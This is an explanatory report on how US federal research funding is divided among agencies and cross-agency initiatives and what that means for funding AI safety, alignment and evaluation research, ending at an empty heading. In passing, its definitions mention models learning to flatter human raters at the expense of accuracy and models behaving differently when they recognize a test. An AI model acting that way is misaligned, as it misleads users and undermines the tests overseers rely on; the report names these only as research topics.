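# How fragmented US government funding shapes AI safety research

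## How US research money is divided among agencies

The US Congress appropriates research money to individual departments and agencies rather than to a central fund. Each spends most of it on its own mission: the Department of Defense on weapons and the science behind them, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on disease, and the Department of Energy on energy, physics and the nuclear stockpile. When a subject matters to many agencies, the White House or Congress often sets up a *cross-agency initiative*, which groups their related research under one name and one plan, usually without money of its own. Nanotechnology, computing and climate change each have one. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the same agencies, so the record of these older initiatives is relevant to how the government might pay for it.

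Such initiatives may not lead to new research. Once a nanotechnology initiative exists, an agency that already pays for research on microchips can report it as nanotechnology. This is called *relabeling*, which means counting existing or loosely related spending under a new heading without changing what researchers do. Its opposite is *additionality*, the research that would not have happened without the initiative.

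Federal research money is spread unevenly. Federal research and development (R&D) funding came to an estimated $192.2 billion in fiscal year 2025, which began on October 1, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). That total includes the development of new products and the construction of facilities. Research alone accounted for $95.2 billion, according to preliminary figures in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Preliminary federal obligations for research, by agency and field of R&D*. About 5 percent of the research money, $5.1 billion, went to computer and information sciences. The main funders draw on different appropriations bills.

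| Agency | All R&D, FY2025 (estimate) | Computer and information science research, FY2025 | Appropriations bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | $91.9 billion | $1.86 billion | Defense |
| NIH | $46.0 billion | none reported | Labor, Health and Education; Interior and Environment |
| Department of Energy | $19.9 billion | $1.73 billion | Energy and Water |
| NASA | $11.0 billion | none reported | Commerce, Justice, Science |
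| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $7.0 billion | $0.89 billion | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| Department of Commerce | $3.9 billion | $0.21 billion | Commerce, Justice, Science |

### From the President's request to a grant

Staff at NSF, which supports basic research outside medicine, first draft the agency's budget. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, then revises and approves the draft and puts it into the President's annual request to Congress. The President sent the first version of the fiscal year 2026 request on May 2, 2025. It would have cut NSF's R&D funding by 55 percent.

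Congress can ignore the budget request. It passes twelve regular appropriations bills a year, nine of which typically contain most of the R&D money. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill funds NSF, along with NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. According to the Congressional Research Service, legislators mostly decide R&D funding agency by agency, as part of each agency's overall budget, and often in accounts that also pay for other things. Analysts calculate government-wide R&D figures from the agencies' budgets. Federal spending on AI safety has no single budget line, so a member of Congress who wanted to double it could not do so by changing one number.

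Fiscal year 2026 began with a lapse in appropriations, and a stopgap law then held most programs at the previous year's funding level. Congress eventually gave NSF $8.8 billion, 3 percent less than the year before and 124 percent more than the President had requested.

Money that Congress has appropriated may still not reach a laboratory. OMB releases it to the agency in portions, a step called apportionment, and an administration can redirect money the agency has not yet committed. During the lapse in appropriations, the Trump administration directed the Department of Defense to pay military personnel from unspent 2025 funds, including a reported $8 billion of research money.

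Congress puts most of NSF's research money into one large account. It usually gives instructions for particular programs in the reports and statements that accompany the spending bill, as the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) notes. Within those limits, NSF's managers divide the account among fields and programs. A program officer, a scientist on the agency's staff, then invites proposals, sends them to outside reviewers and recommends which ones to fund. A senior manager approves the choice, and a grants office makes the award, normally to a university.

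The early steps in the funding process set how much each agency gets. Research questions are mostly chosen at the end, by the scientists who propose them and the program officer who picks among the proposals. An initiative that changes only the early steps may therefore not change the questions.

### What the White House offices can order

Of the three White House bodies involved, OMB has the most power. It can shrink a program or insist on one before the budget request goes to Congress. It can also set a *budget fence*, which bars an agency from moving an initiative's money to other uses. OMB also decides what counts as R&D. Beginning with fiscal year 2017, it replaced the category "development" with the narrower "experimental development", which removed a block of Defense Department spending from the federal R&D total without requiring any project to end. OMB cannot appropriate money or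 make Congress follow the request.

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House science office, in 1976 to advise the President. OSTP leads coordination among agencies, helps OMB review their research budgets, and issues a yearly memorandum on research priorities jointly with OMB. Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025) summarizes the latest one. OSTP has a budget of just under $8 million and, for 2026, an estimated 33 positions. It has no research money to distribute, so its priorities affect laboratories only if OMB, Congress or the agencies act on them.

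Agencies coordinate science policy through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which OSTP manages. Its subcommittees bring agency officials together, write research strategies and collect figures on spending. They have no appropriation to divide among member agencies, and signing a joint plan does not change an agency's budget.

### Three initiatives

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000, in his budget request for fiscal year 2001, and Congress wrote it into law with the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. It began with six agencies, according to Sargent's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2014). The initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* puts the 2026 request at $1.45 billion across 10 agencies and the total since 2001 at nearly $47 billion. Agencies sort this spending into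 five subject categories called *Program Component Areas*. National Law Review's *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) lists "responsible development of nanotechnology" among them.

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) goes back to the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service, several agencies were then running supercomputing programs with no central body to plan across them. The latest figures, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), cover 24 agencies and offices, 20 of them with money in the 2026 request. That request totals $7.8 billion, including $2.8 billion for AI, compared with an estimated $11.6 billion for the whole program in 2025. The drop may overstate the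 actual cut, because the 2026 figures reflect the President's proposal, and by the time the council published them in May 2026, Congress had funded NSF at more than twice the level requested.

The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP) began as a presidential initiative in 1989, and Congress wrote it into law in the Global Change Research Act of 1990. It has covered 15 departments and agencies, with reported spending of about $4 billion in 2023, the last year on record, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025). The program has no authority over its members' missions or budgets. Its coordination office cost $8.1 million in 2020. The administration halted the program in April 2025, and the White House confirmed in July 2026 that the program would return, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The halt did not by itself cut the members'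 research funding, because Congress appropriates that money directly to the agencies.

All three totals come from a *crosscut*, a budget table that adds up what many agencies say they spend on one subject. Auditors have found problems with such tables, and the 2025 figures suggest why. NIH reported no computer science research to the statistics center that year, yet NITRD's table lists almost $3 billion for NIH, more than for any other agency. Both entries can be defensible, because the statistics center sorts research by scientific field, while NITRD includes the data systems and computing inside medical programs. Estimates of government spending on computing research therefore vary widely depending on the table used.

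### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, uses three standard terms for work that several agencies share. *Fragmentation* means that more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and that the work could be done better. *Overlap* means that agencies or programs have similar goals, use similar activities to reach them, or serve similar people. *Duplication*, the narrowest term, means that two or more programs do the same thing or provide the same service for the same people.

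Suppose NIST and the Department of Energy both study how to test AI systems. Their work is fragmented if better planning between them would improve it. Their programs overlap if both build tests of whether a model can help an attacker break into computers. If both pay for the same test of the same model and give the result to the same officials, their work is duplicate and one of them is wasting its money.

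GAO acknowledges in *Opportunities to Reduce Duplication, Overlap, and Fragmentation* (2026) that several agencies may belong in one area because the problem is large or complex. The trouble comes when nobody manages the arrangement. Having several agencies in a field can also help research, because two teams that attack one problem by different methods can check each other's work, and a scientist turned down by a program officer at one agency can try another.

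These terms describe agencies that are already working on something. They are of little use when every agency considers a question to be another agency's job. A *neglected question* is one whose value to the public is high compared with the money and people devoted to it. Merging two overlapping programs doesn't help such a question unless someone spends the savings on it.

### What counts as AI safety research

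*AI safety research*, the broadest of the terms in use, covers work on preventing harm from AI systems, whether from accidents, attacks or deliberate misuse. One example is a project that looks for ways to stop intruders from corrupting a model's training data.

*Alignment research* is the part of this work concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and checking whether they do. For example, developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, which may teach a model to flatter the rater at the expense of accuracy. Alignment research includes detecting this flattery and changing the training to remove it.

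*Evaluation research* measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, and studies how reliable those measurements are. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this work when it tests American and foreign systems for capabilities, weaknesses and security threats. So does a statistician who studies whether good scores on such tests predict good behavior in ordinary use. Evaluation overlaps with alignment, since a test of whether a model deceives its users belongs to both.

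Federal budget tables contain no figure for alignment research. They break AI spending down only by agency and Program Component Area, so an estimate has to start from individual programs and grants. The National Science and Technology Council lists six focus areas for AI research, and none has "safety" or "alignment" in its name. The closest match to alignment is a phrase under "security and resilience" about the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", which means the ability to understand what a model is doing and to direct it. Evaluation is covered more clearly, in a focus area for standards and benchmarks.

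### Three tests of an initiative

Whether an initiative changes research is really several questions, and they can have different answers:

1. Did total spending on the subject rise because of the initiative? This is additionality measured in money.
2. Did money move from some topics to others within the subject?
3. Did a question that nobody funded get a funder?

A federal initiative can relabel existing research and improve coordination at the same time. Suppose a group of agencies spends $100 million a year on testing AI systems. Congress creates an initiative, and the next crosscut shows $150 million. Of the $50 million increase, $45 million is old cybersecurity work that the agencies now count as AI testing, and $5 million is new spending. But the officials who compile the table also discover that three agencies are funding tests of programming skill and none is funding research on whether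 models behave differently when they recognize a test. One program officer then drops a $2 million programming benchmark and funds that research instead.

Conversely, Congress could add $50 million, and program officers could spend all of it on the kinds of projects they already liked.

Spending totals alone are weak evidence even on the first question. NNI funding grew fourfold from its first year to a peak of $1.9 billion in 2010, then fell to about $1.5 billion by 2014. The growth up to 2010 looks like money the initiative added, but some of it might have come anyway, since federal nanoscale research, as Sargent notes, had been under way for more than ten years before the initiative began. The cause of growth is even less clear in the global change crosscut. The entry for the Department of Health and Human Services rises from $30 million in 2022 to $187 million in 2023, after adjustment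 for inflation, and the table doesn't show whether the department funded more global change research or counted more of its research under that heading.

Answering the first question requires totals based on a constant definition and a rough estimate of what agencies would have spent anyway. Tracking movement between topics requires several years of figures by topic, with categories that don't change. Even those figures are too coarse for neglected questions, because a first grant on a new problem may be worth a few hundred thousand dollars and be lost in rounding. Evidence about neglected questions has to come from the grants themselves, or from program officers who can explain why they made them.

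## Why separate agency missions leave some questions unfunded and fund others twice

Agency officials judge a research question by how much the answer would help their own agency's mission. They have little reason to consider its value to other agencies or to people outside the government. This can leave a valuable question unfunded or lead several agencies to pay for the same answer.

### A model with five agencies

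Suppose any of five agencies could pay for research that costs *c*. Its results are worth *v*₁ to the first agency's mission, *v*₂ to the second's, and so on, and *b* to people outside the government. An agency pays when the value to its own mission exceeds *c*. The public gains whenever *v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄ + *v*₅ + *b* exceeds *c*, which is a much easier condition to meet.

For example, research on how well an AI model's safety test scores predict its behavior in ordinary use might cost $10 million and be worth $6 million to each of five agencies that buy or regulate AI. An agency that paid for it alone would lose $4 million, so none would pay. The public would miss out on research worth $30 million to the agencies alone, three times its cost.

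The gap between what research is worth and what any one agency will pay for it grows when people outside government also benefit. Suppose an answer is worth $1 million to each of five agencies and $40 million to companies and their customers. The research is worth $45 million in total, but an agency that counted only its own benefit would pay no more than $1 million. Agencies do count some outside benefits, since NIH exists to help patients, but each counts mainly those within its own subject.

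Now suppose that the answer is worth $12 million to each agency. Each would gain $2 million even if it paid the full $10 million alone. If the agencies don't consult each other, all five may pay, and the government would spend $50 million on an answer it could have had for $10 million. This is duplication in GAO's narrow sense. An auditor can find it by comparing lists of grants, but those lists wouldn't reveal the unfunded question in the earlier case.

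The agencies could close the gap by sharing the cost. If all five paid $2 million, each would gain $4 million after its payment. But an agency that paid nothing while the other four paid would gain the full $6 million, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

Agencies have more worthwhile proposals than money, so a question that only breaks even in this model would rarely be funded. If every agency required a return of at least one and a half times the cost, the question worth $12 million to each would also go unfunded, despite its total value of $60 million. NSF is a partial exception. Its mission covers science in general, so it can support research that is only slightly useful to any one department, but it accounts for less than a fifth of federal research spending on computer and information science. The model shows the direction of the incentives, but it shows their strength only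 if the estimates are right, and nobody can reliably put a dollar value on an answer in advance.

### The case for several funders

A second grant for the same question may not be wasteful, because agencies often don't know in advance whether an unusual idea is worth funding.

Suppose five funders judge an idea independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of backing it. The chance that all five reject it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one backs it is about 67 percent, compared with 20 percent if there were only one funder.

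A figure as low as 0.2 can arise without hostile officials. If the outside reviewers, the program officer and the senior manager at NSF each independently approve an unusual idea with probability 0.6, it passes all three about 22 percent of the time. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, gives the example of a 100-step process that succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time even though each step works 99 percent of the time.

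Having several funders risks duplication. With the same five funders, there is a 26 percent chance that two or more back the same idea. Bad ideas also get five chances at funding. The case for several funders therefore depends on a good unusual idea being worth much more than a bad one costs, which is plausible for small exploratory grants but much less so for a large laboratory.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article begins with an emergency landing in which the pilot of Landau's plane used other features of the aircraft to make up for a problem with the rudder. Landau explained that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

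Landau then applied a result of the mathematician John von Neumann to public administration. Each spare part added to a system cuts the chance that the whole system fails by a further factor. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor later illustrated this with car brakes, in a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street. If one brake circuit fails with probability 1/10, two independent circuits both fail with probability 1/100, and three with probability 1/1,000.

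Another of Landau's arguments may matter more for research. Any policy is an experiment, and officials can't tell whether it was a mistake without something to compare it with. Landau wanted agencies to follow several separate, competing strategies at once. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this to the F-35 fighter, a single program that left the Pentagon with little to measure it against. It also discusses space launch, where the Department of Defense was paying over $400 million per launch on average, and it took a rival, SpaceX, to show that a launch could cost less than $100 million.

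Landau later became more hostile to efficiency as a goal. In *The arrogance of optimism*, Landau and Chisholm (1988) argue that asking whether an organization is efficient makes no sense before knowing whether it is effective. Chrysler, for example, had eliminated its parts inventory to save money, and a strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. They want managers to look for the failures that would do the most damage and add backups there, rather than duplicate everything. On that view, two independent teams are easier to justify for a test that decides whether officials trust an AI system than for a survey of its users.

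### When funders are not independent

All of these calculations hold only if failures are independent. In the NASA conference presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) explains that if a single event can disable every backup at once, adding backups cannot reduce the chance of failure below the chance of that event.

Research funders can fail together in several ways. All the cases in the table have the same five funders, each with a 0.2 chance of backing the idea when it judges freely, and differ only in what the funders share.

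| What the funders share | Chance that at least one backs the idea |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| A 30% risk that political leaders rule the topic out everywhere | 47% |
| One priority list, which all five follow half of the time | 44% |
| Two review panels, one serving three funders and one serving two | 36% |
| One review panel, whose verdict all five follow | 20% |

Two panels make only two separate decisions, so the idea's chance of being funded is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. With the priority list, the chance is 20 percent half of the time, when every funder follows the list, and 67 percent the other half. Adding funders would raise the chance in the political and priority-list cases, but even fifty funders could not raise it above 70 percent in the political case or 60 percent in the priority-list case. If all the funders still followed the same one or two panels, adding more would not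 help at all.

The idea gets one grant on average whether the five funders judge it separately or all follow one panel. But with a single panel it gets either five grants or none, so independent funders spread the same money over more ideas.

US agencies fall between these extremes. They have different staff and missions, and usually their own reviewers, but they share OMB, a White House list of research priorities and, for NSF, NASA and NIST, an appropriations bill. For machines, Jones recommends using components of different designs and sharing as little control and power as possible. The nearest equivalents for research would be separate reviewers and funding sources. Jones also estimates that common causes typically account for about a tenth of failures in engineered systems, but there is no reason to expect the same proportion in government.

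A deeper problem with the comparison to machines is that an agency, unlike a brake circuit, may well hold back because another agency might pay. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) presents a formal model in which agencies have their own aims and choose how much effort to make. In the model, extra agencies can help an elected official whose aims differ from theirs, though they help less if even one agency already wants roughly what the official wants. But several agencies can also do worse than one, because each leaves the work to the others.

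In the five-agency example, suppose the question is worth $12 million to each agency, and each knows the other four could also pay. An agency that pays certainly gains $2 million. An agency that waits gains $12 million if another agency pays, and nothing otherwise. Waiting and paying are equally attractive when there is a one-in-six chance that another agency pays. If all five agencies behave alike, this happens when each pays with a probability of about 4.5 percent. The chance that nobody pays is then about 80 percent, whereas an agency that was the only one able to pay would certainly have done so.

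If the agencies all know that a question belongs to one of them, that agency pays for the research and the others can safely wait. The same question could therefore get five grants, one grant or none, depending on what the agencies know about each other and whether one of them is responsible for it.

### Why researchers choose similar projects

Even independent funders can only choose among the proposals they receive, and scientists may all propose much the same thing. The standard economic analysis of this problem comes from Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. They start from the observation that scientists working separately often make the same discovery. Some of this is acceptable. Since the outcome of any project is uncertain, society generally does well to have several running at once, unless one large project has big advantages of scale. But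 once somebody has made a discovery, others can use it over and over without wearing it out, so making it again adds nothing. (They set aside independent confirmation, which does have value.)

Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, in their model, two competing research teams choose projects that are too similar. Each team picks one project from a range that runs from conventional to unusual. Projects close together in that range tend to succeed or fail together, and unusual ones cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward.

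For example, suppose two teams pursue a discovery worth 100. A team that succeeds alone gets the full reward, and if both succeed they split it. The conventional method works with probability 0.4, and if both teams use it, they succeed or fail together. Each team can then expect 20, and society can expect 40. If one team switches to an unusual method that works with probability 0.2, independently of the other, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 52 percent, and society's expected gain rises to 52. But the team that switches can expect only 16, while its rival's expected reward rises from 20 to 36. The team therefore stays with the conventional method, even though switching would be better for society.

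This result depends on the unusual method being worse in some way when judged by itself. If it also worked with probability 0.4, the team that switched could expect 32, so it would gladly switch. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, find in their own model that neither firms nor society prefer similar projects as such. Competition therefore makes projects too similar when researchers who choose unusual methods bear the resulting loss themselves, but not in every case.

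*The road not taken* (Letina 2016) models competing firms and finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication. A merger of two firms also reduces duplication, but it reduces variety too. If agencies behave like these firms, merging two overlapping programs would save money but lose some ideas.

Agencies may not behave like these firms, though. A program officer doesn't collect a winner's prize and may even get credit for a grant unlike everyone else's. The argument applies more directly to the scientists, who compete to be first no matter who pays them. If five agencies wait for proposals from the same few hundred researchers, they may all receive similar ones. To get variety, the agencies might have to ask for it or pay extra.

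### Matching research to public needs

A research *portfolio* is the set of projects that a funder, or a group of funders, supports. The word comes from finance, where an investor spreads money over many assets to reduce risk. Wallace and Rafols (2015) argue in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy* that the comparison breaks down for public research. An investor can estimate a share's likely return and volatility in money, but a science agency usually can't estimate a project's chance of success, and people disagree about what success would be worth.

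This gives a funder two separate reasons to diversify. Nobody knows which approach will work, so an agency that wants a vaccine should try several routes to one. People also disagree about goals, so the agency should fund other ways of dealing with an epidemic too, such as better hygiene or surveillance. An agency could try many routes to a vaccine and still neglect these other responses. Likewise, ten projects that use different methods to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions would do nothing for someone whose main concern is whether the chatbot flatters its users.

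Wallace and Rafols want funders to compare current research with what society needs, and to judge the portfolio as a whole. Nobody can judge an agency's choices from its budget alone, because specializing narrowly may be right if other agencies cover the rest, and diversifying may only add to what they already do. This approach requires somebody to decide what society needs. Wallace and Rafols want public deliberation to settle that, but say little about who would then have the authority to move the money.

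### Evidence on whether several funders widen the range

A direct test would compare the number of topics studied in fields with one funder and in fields with several. The closest studies mostly track money, and they give some reason to doubt that funders support the topics others neglect.

*The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016) tracked funding for 3,460 combinations of university and science field from 2010 to 2014. When federal funding for a field at a university rose by 1 percent, funding rose on average by 0.47 percent from industry, 0.41 percent from nonprofits, and 0.22 percent from state and local governments. This suggests that other funders tended to follow federal money rather than fill the gaps it left. But the study cannot establish cause and effect, and its statistical model failed one of its own checks for all three types of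 funder. It also treats computer science at a university as a single field, so it would miss a foundation that paid for a neglected topic within a well-funded department.

Philanthropy sometimes fills gaps in government funding and sometimes adds money to fields the government already supports. Murray (2013), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, gives examples of both. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen helped pay for a telescope to search for signals from other civilizations, a project that never had secure government support. David Koch gave $100 million for cancer research at MIT, where the scientists already held more than 100 grants from the government and foundations. Murray finds that science philanthropy is heavily concentrated in applied medical research, which the government also funds generously, and warns that it may ignore other important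 fields. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology's *What Can Science Philanthropy Do?* is more favorable, calling philanthropy a particularly important supporter of risky work that government and business are reluctant to fund. These views are compatible, because a donor can fund a risky project in a field that already attracts plenty of money.

Some evidence from within a single agency also suggests that a unit's mission limits its topics. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) compares NSF divisions that fund education research. Proposals to the graduate education division each combined many subjects, such as mentoring, ethics and careers, yet the division as a whole covered relatively few topics. The study attributes this narrow range to the division's focus on its core mission of training future researchers. Proposals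 to the undergraduate division were individually the narrowest, but together they covered the most topics.

### Where to expect gaps

Under the model, agencies should fund the same research when the answer matters greatly to several of their missions and officials can easily show results. A test of whether an AI system can help someone break into a computer network fits this description, since military, energy and civilian agencies all have networks to defend.

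Gaps should be most common where many agencies would each benefit a little, because a question gets funded only if it is important enough to at least one agency. Research on how far AI tests can be trusted in general, for example, may be modestly useful to every agency but not important enough for any one of them to fund.

Questions whose results are hard to measure may also go unfunded. Suppose an answer is worth $12 million to an agency, but its officials can document only half of that to OMB or Congress. The question then appears to be worth $6 million, and an agency that would have funded it at its full value no longer does. *The optimal management of research portfolios* adds that risky projects are harder to monitor, and concludes that research managers should be cautious in choosing them. This may be sensible advice for each manager, but if every agency follows it, they will all avoid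 the same projects.

Finally, a question may go unfunded because no agency is responsible for it, even when several would find it worth the money. Each can point to another agency that seems better suited, and no official has to explain why the work didn't happen. More money might not help, because these agencies can already afford the research, but one of them needs to know that the others won't pay for it.

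## How cross-agency budget totals are assembled and what auditors found

An official deciding whether to fund research on a question needs to know what other agencies already pay for, and a member of Congress may want to know whether an initiative has raised spending. Both would naturally look at a crosscut, which adds up the spending that agencies report. A crosscut is closer to a survey than to a set of accounts, because its total depends on what each agency chooses to report as well as on what it spends. The total can therefore rise without any new research.

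### From the data call to the published table

The cross-agency budget table that covers AI belongs to NITRD, the computing research program. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside scientists and executives, reviews the program every few years. PCAST's *Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2024) explains much of how the table is assembled.

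Every year NITRD's coordination office, which had 17 staff in late 2024, sends the agencies a request for budget data, known as a "data call". The resulting table shows budgets for the last completed year, the current year, and the year for which the President is requesting money.

The agencies then need definitions, and NITRD provides a short description of each of its 12 Program Component Areas. According to NITRD's page on AI spending, AI got its own category only with the fiscal year 2020 budget request, after an executive order called for a standard way of counting AI research. The new category changed how research was counted and did not itself start any.

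The boundaries between categories rest largely on examples. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), the AI category includes general machine-learning methods and security problems specific to AI, such as attacks that exploit flaws in a system's goals. Other cybersecurity research goes under security, robotics research under robotics, and broad questions about human-machine interaction under a fourth category. Alignment research could fall under several of these categories. For example, a study of how people's ratings mislead a model might reasonably count as AI or as human-machine interaction.

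Each agency next decides which of its research counts as part of NITRD, according to PCAST. NIH, for example, uses keywords to find relevant projects in its medical research. Agencies have a small incentive not to overcount, because they share the cost of the coordination office under a formula based on past NITRD spending. But the office is tiny compared with the program, and agencies also like to show that they are active in a fashionable field. In PCAST's view, the present categories seem mainly to help agencies highlight their work with current technology.

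After choosing its projects, the agency assigns each dollar to one category in the main table. A second table lists the AI portion of programs in the other categories, such as the AI work in a robotics program. NITRD calls the money in the AI category "core AI" and these additional portions the "AI crosscut".

A single program can still end up in two categories. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, ran a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, on protecting AI systems from inputs designed to fool them. When the program ended, DARPA cited its completion as a reason for lower spending on both AI and large-scale data analysis, so the AI category alone would have left out part of the program.

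Finally, the National Science and Technology Council publishes the combined table as a supplement to the President's budget. The figures are *budget authority* (legal permission to commit money), not payments to laboratories.

Budget decisions may be over by the time the supplement appears. The supplement for fiscal year 2025 came out in November 2024, a month after that year had begun. The National Science and Technology Council published the next one in May 2026, a year after the President's request and in the eighth month of fiscal year 2026. A table published that late can't help Congress decide on the request it describes. It is useful only as a record of what agencies have spent, and that requires the counting method to stay the same from year to year.

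### Four ways to relabel

Relabeling can enter at nearly every step, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

| What the agency does | Example |
|---|---|
| Counts the use of a technology as research on it | A cancer study that uses an AI model to read scans appears as AI research |
| Counts a whole program when only part of it is relevant | A weather satellite that also collects climate data appears in full as climate spending |
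| Counts equipment as research | The purchase and running of a supercomputer appear as computing research |
| Changes what it covers from one year to the next | A program that began ten years ago appears for the first time and looks like growth |

The first three problems make the total too large in any given year, but the trend might still be informative if agencies made the same choices every year. A change in coverage is worse for anyone trying to measure additionality, because it looks exactly like new money.

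### Research on computing and research that uses it

PCAST first measured the problem in its 2010 review of NITRD. NIH was then reporting about $1 billion a year as computing research, but PCAST found that only 2 to 11 percent of it, or $20 million to $110 million, was core computing research. The rest could still be valuable, as when a biologist uses a large database to find the genes behind a disease, but such work does not produce better databases.

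NIH's entry has since grown to nearly $3 billion. If the 2010 percentages still held, which can't be assumed, between $60 million and $330 million of that would be core research.

The 2024 review gives three reasons why NIH reports more than any other agency: much of modern medical research relies on heavy computing, NIH has a very large budget, and it is good at finding the relevant projects. An agency that searched its grants less thoroughly would report less, even if it did the same work. PCAST warns Congress and OMB against concluding that NIH leads the government in developing new computing tools. It thinks informed observers might give that role to NSF, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense together.

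Even with the published tables and access to officials, PCAST could not separate research *on* a topic from research *using* it. NIH's largest category is large-scale data analysis, and PCAST could not tell how much of that money went to improving methods of analysis and how much to health studies using existing methods. It had the same difficulty with NSF.

Its remedy is to split the money in every category four ways:

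1. research that advances the technology itself;
2. research that uses the technology for the agency's mission;
3. investment in infrastructure, such as computers and data centers;
4. the cost of running that infrastructure.

Suppose an agency reports $100 million for AI. It spends $15 million on ways to inspect what a model is doing, $60 million on using models to search for new drugs, $15 million on computers, and $10 million on electricity and technicians. The current table would show $100 million. PCAST's scheme would show that only $15 million went to research on AI itself.

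This would only partly help anyone looking for alignment research, because the first group would combine work on making models safer with work on making them faster. Evaluation research would also be hard to place. A health agency that studies when a diagnostic model makes mistakes is both learning about AI and serving its own mission, so two agencies could put identical studies in different groups.

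PCAST recognized that the full scheme might be too much work at first, so it suggested starting with a simpler split between research that advances a technology and spending on its use and infrastructure. The supplement published in May 2026 includes neither breakdown.

In the 2024 figures, the category for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications accounts for $1.9 billion, or 17 percent of the NITRD total. It includes buying and operating supercomputers and writing software for them. A new supercomputer can raise reported research spending by hundreds of millions of dollars in a year when no additional scientist receives a grant, though there is a case for counting these machines because researchers need them.

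The categories are also out of date. PCAST judged that they reflect the information technology of a decade earlier more than they offer useful guidance for the future. They did not change from the 1990s until 2015, and later revisions were modest. PCAST attributes this to slow decision-making across many agencies and to agencies' reluctance to disrupt their record keeping. It recommends that the coordination office design a new set without regard to the old one. As of May 2026, NITRD was still using the same 12 categories.

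Changing the budget categories interrupts the record of how spending has moved between topics. PCAST accepts this and argues that such breaks should be rare, but that the old categories had become too irrelevant to keep. Publishing a few years of figures under both the old and new categories would reduce the disruption.

Despite these criticisms, PCAST's first finding was that NITRD "continues to be useful and cost-effective". PCAST based this on the agencies' satisfaction with the program's coordination, their view that the coordination office was worth what they paid for it, and the quality of the staff and documents. These are reasons to think the meetings help, but they don't show how much research would have happened without the program, so its effect on what gets funded could be large or negligible.

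### Whole programs in the climate totals

The best evidence on partly relevant programs comes from climate spending, where Congress required OMB to compile its own crosscut. OMB's totals cover far more than USGCRP, the research program. For fiscal year 2017, OMB reported $13.2 billion in proposed climate funding, including about $9.0 billion for clean energy technology and $1.4 billion for international assistance. Only $2.8 billion, or 21 percent, was in the science category, which includes USGCRP.

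For GAO's *Climate Change* (2018), auditors reviewed the budget documents of six departments and agencies that accounted for $11.4 billion of the climate funding OMB reported for 2017. They found 18 programs, out of 533, whose descriptions gave climate change as the main focus. Those 18 accounted for $632 million, about 6 percent of the six agencies' reported climate funding. The other 94 percent supported programs with several purposes.

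Of the 515 multipurpose programs, 331 developed clean energy technology. Their main aims included cheaper energy, less dependence on foreign fuel, economic development and cleaner air. Another 137 supported science that also had other uses, such as weather forecasting.

GAO classified programs by how agencies described them, and a program with several purposes can still do a great deal for one of them, so the 94 percent does not measure how much climate spending was merely relabeled. A solar energy program lowers emissions even if Congress created it to save on imported oil. NSF had no program with climate change as its main purpose, but it funds climate research through broader programs. The six agencies were not a representative sample, so the percentage may not hold for the rest of the government.

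The figure applies even less to USGCRP. All $632 million for research programs devoted to climate fell within OMB's science category, where it made up at least 23 percent of the money, a much larger share than it had of the overall total.

The 94 percent figure shows how little a crosscut reveals about additionality. Many of the energy programs would probably have existed even if Congress had never taken an interest in climate change, for the sake of energy security or lower bills. An AI safety crosscut would have the same weakness if it counted, for example, all research on reliable software, which is relevant to AI safety but which the government has other reasons to fund.

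Crosscuts can include a lot of loosely related work and still leave out some of the most relevant spending. OMB staff told GAO that if an agency built a sea wall higher than usual to allow for rising seas, it might not record any of the cost as climate spending. Similarly, an agency that tests an AI system carefully before buying it may record the cost of testing as part of the purchase rather than as AI safety spending.

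GAO found no sign of overlap among the 18 dedicated programs, because they had different purposes and audiences or worked at different scales. But it had not examined the full range of climate programs, so it recommended that OMB give Congress a detailed analysis of any fragmented, overlapping or duplicative programs. It also recommended that OMB report spending on programs that climate change would make more expensive, such as disaster aid and flood insurance. OMB staff generally agreed with the findings but rejected both recommendations, saying existing budget procedures already covered these matters.

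### Growth that came from counting more

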